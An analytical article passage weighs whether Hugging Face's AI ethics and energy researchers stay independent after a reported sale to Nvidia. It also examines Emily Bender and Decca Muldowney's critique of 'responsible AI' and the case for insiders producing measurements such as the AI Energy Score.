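The researchers have published a fair amount that their employer, its investors or its eventual buyer had no reason to welcome. The study of BLOOM's footprint noted that Nvidia did not disclose the emissions from making its chips. The AI Energy Score included an unflattering result for Hugging Face's own SmolLM3. Luccioni and her co-authors criticised the kind of carbon accounting that Google, an investor, relies on. About five weeks after the company released a free library for building agents, four of its researchers opposed building fully autonomous ones. Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman helped write a paper calling for compulsory disclosure, although model cards on Hugging Face's platform are voluntary.

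There is much less evidence that Hugging Face's researchers influence the company than that they are free to publish. A month after the paper on agents, the company told the EU that loss of control was implausible. Its filing to the White House that March, which Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman wrote themselves, did not mention bias, and neither did the letter on open weights. Hugging Face seems to let its researchers say what they like and then follow their advice when it suits the business. That would be better than how Google treated Mitchell and Gebru, but it would not let the researchers constrain the company.

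Luccioni's departure is poor evidence either way. She left to start her own firm nearly four months before the deal, and BetaKit's coverage does not describe a quarrel.

The sale will test the researchers' independence more than anything before it. Delangue says that everyone at Hugging Face will join Nvidia, and none of the four promises covers the freedom to publish. The retention shares also give staff a personal stake. Divided equally among the roughly 250 people the company employed in 2025, $1 billion would come to $4 million each. The shares will surely be divided unequally, but an ethics researcher who stays may well own stock whose value depends on growing sales of AI chips.

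Nvidia won't necessarily object to energy research. In August its blog advertised a new system as doing "up to 30x more work per watt", and measurements that reward efficiency can help sell it. Nvidia would be less receptive to advice to use smaller models, run them on computers people already own, or build fewer data centres. The AI Energy Score runs all its official tests on one Nvidia chip. This was a sensible way to compare models fairly while Hugging Face was independent, but under Nvidia's ownership it would also mean that the rating never shows whether a competitor's chip does the same work with less electricity. If the researchers published a comparison in which Nvidia's chip lost, that would be good evidence that they were still free.

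### Bender and Muldowney's objection

Emily Bender, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Mitchell and Gebru, now rejects the whole approach of making AI use more responsible. She and the journalist Decca Muldowney published *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* on 28 August 2026, six days before Nvidia announced the deal. They don't name Hugging Face or its staff, but their criticism applies to the company, which promotes "ethical openness" and helped to create a Responsible AI License.

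They call that ground an "untenable middle", where people admit that AI does harm but leave room for good uses. They list six habits of people who defend it:

- taking criticism of the technology as an accusation against its users
- pointing to vulnerable people whom AI might help
- answering complaints about data centres by mentioning meat or flights
- warning that strong language will put others off
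- citing scientific successes from fields they don't know
- claiming to be careful enough to avoid the dangers themselves

Bender and Muldowney think holding the position means "carrying water" for companies that are clearly bad actors. They suggest that people stop using "AI" as a single category, so that someone who likes software for reading scanned text doesn't have to defend chatbots. They also suggest that people ask what they value and whether they could get it another way.

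The first suggestion is good and close to Luccioni's own case for small models that do one job. The sixth habit is also a problem, because a user who is losing a skill may be the last to notice. But much of the list describes how opponents behave and doesn't show that they are wrong. Comparing a data centre with a flight can be an evasion, but it can also be the only way to find out whether a harm is large. The fifth point has become much less convincing in a few months. Bender and Muldowney say that such successes usually rest on hype about what technology people used, but general-purpose models have since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, with a proof that a computer can check.

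The best reply from people who work in or with companies is that if they refused, the systems would still run and nobody would measure them. More than a billion people will use AI this year regardless of what its critics decide, and a buyer who knows which models waste energy can reduce the harm now. In a 2023 interview with AlgorithmWatch, Solaiman explained how measurements like Luccioni's would help policymakers put pressure on companies. Luccioni now encourages corporate customers to apply similar pressure.

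The reply is persuasive about measurement but less so about employment. Luccioni made her first emissions calculator before she worked at Hugging Face, and a University of Michigan team has measured open models from outside. They needed access to the models, which anyone can get when the weights are published. The record of voluntary reform also supports Bender and Muldowney, since most limitations sections on the Hub were empty when researchers counted them and the makers of the big closed models have mostly ignored the energy rating. Insiders have done best when they produced facts that somebody else, usually a government, could turn into a rule. They can do that work without anyone believing that the companies mean well, as long as their employer lets them publish the facts.
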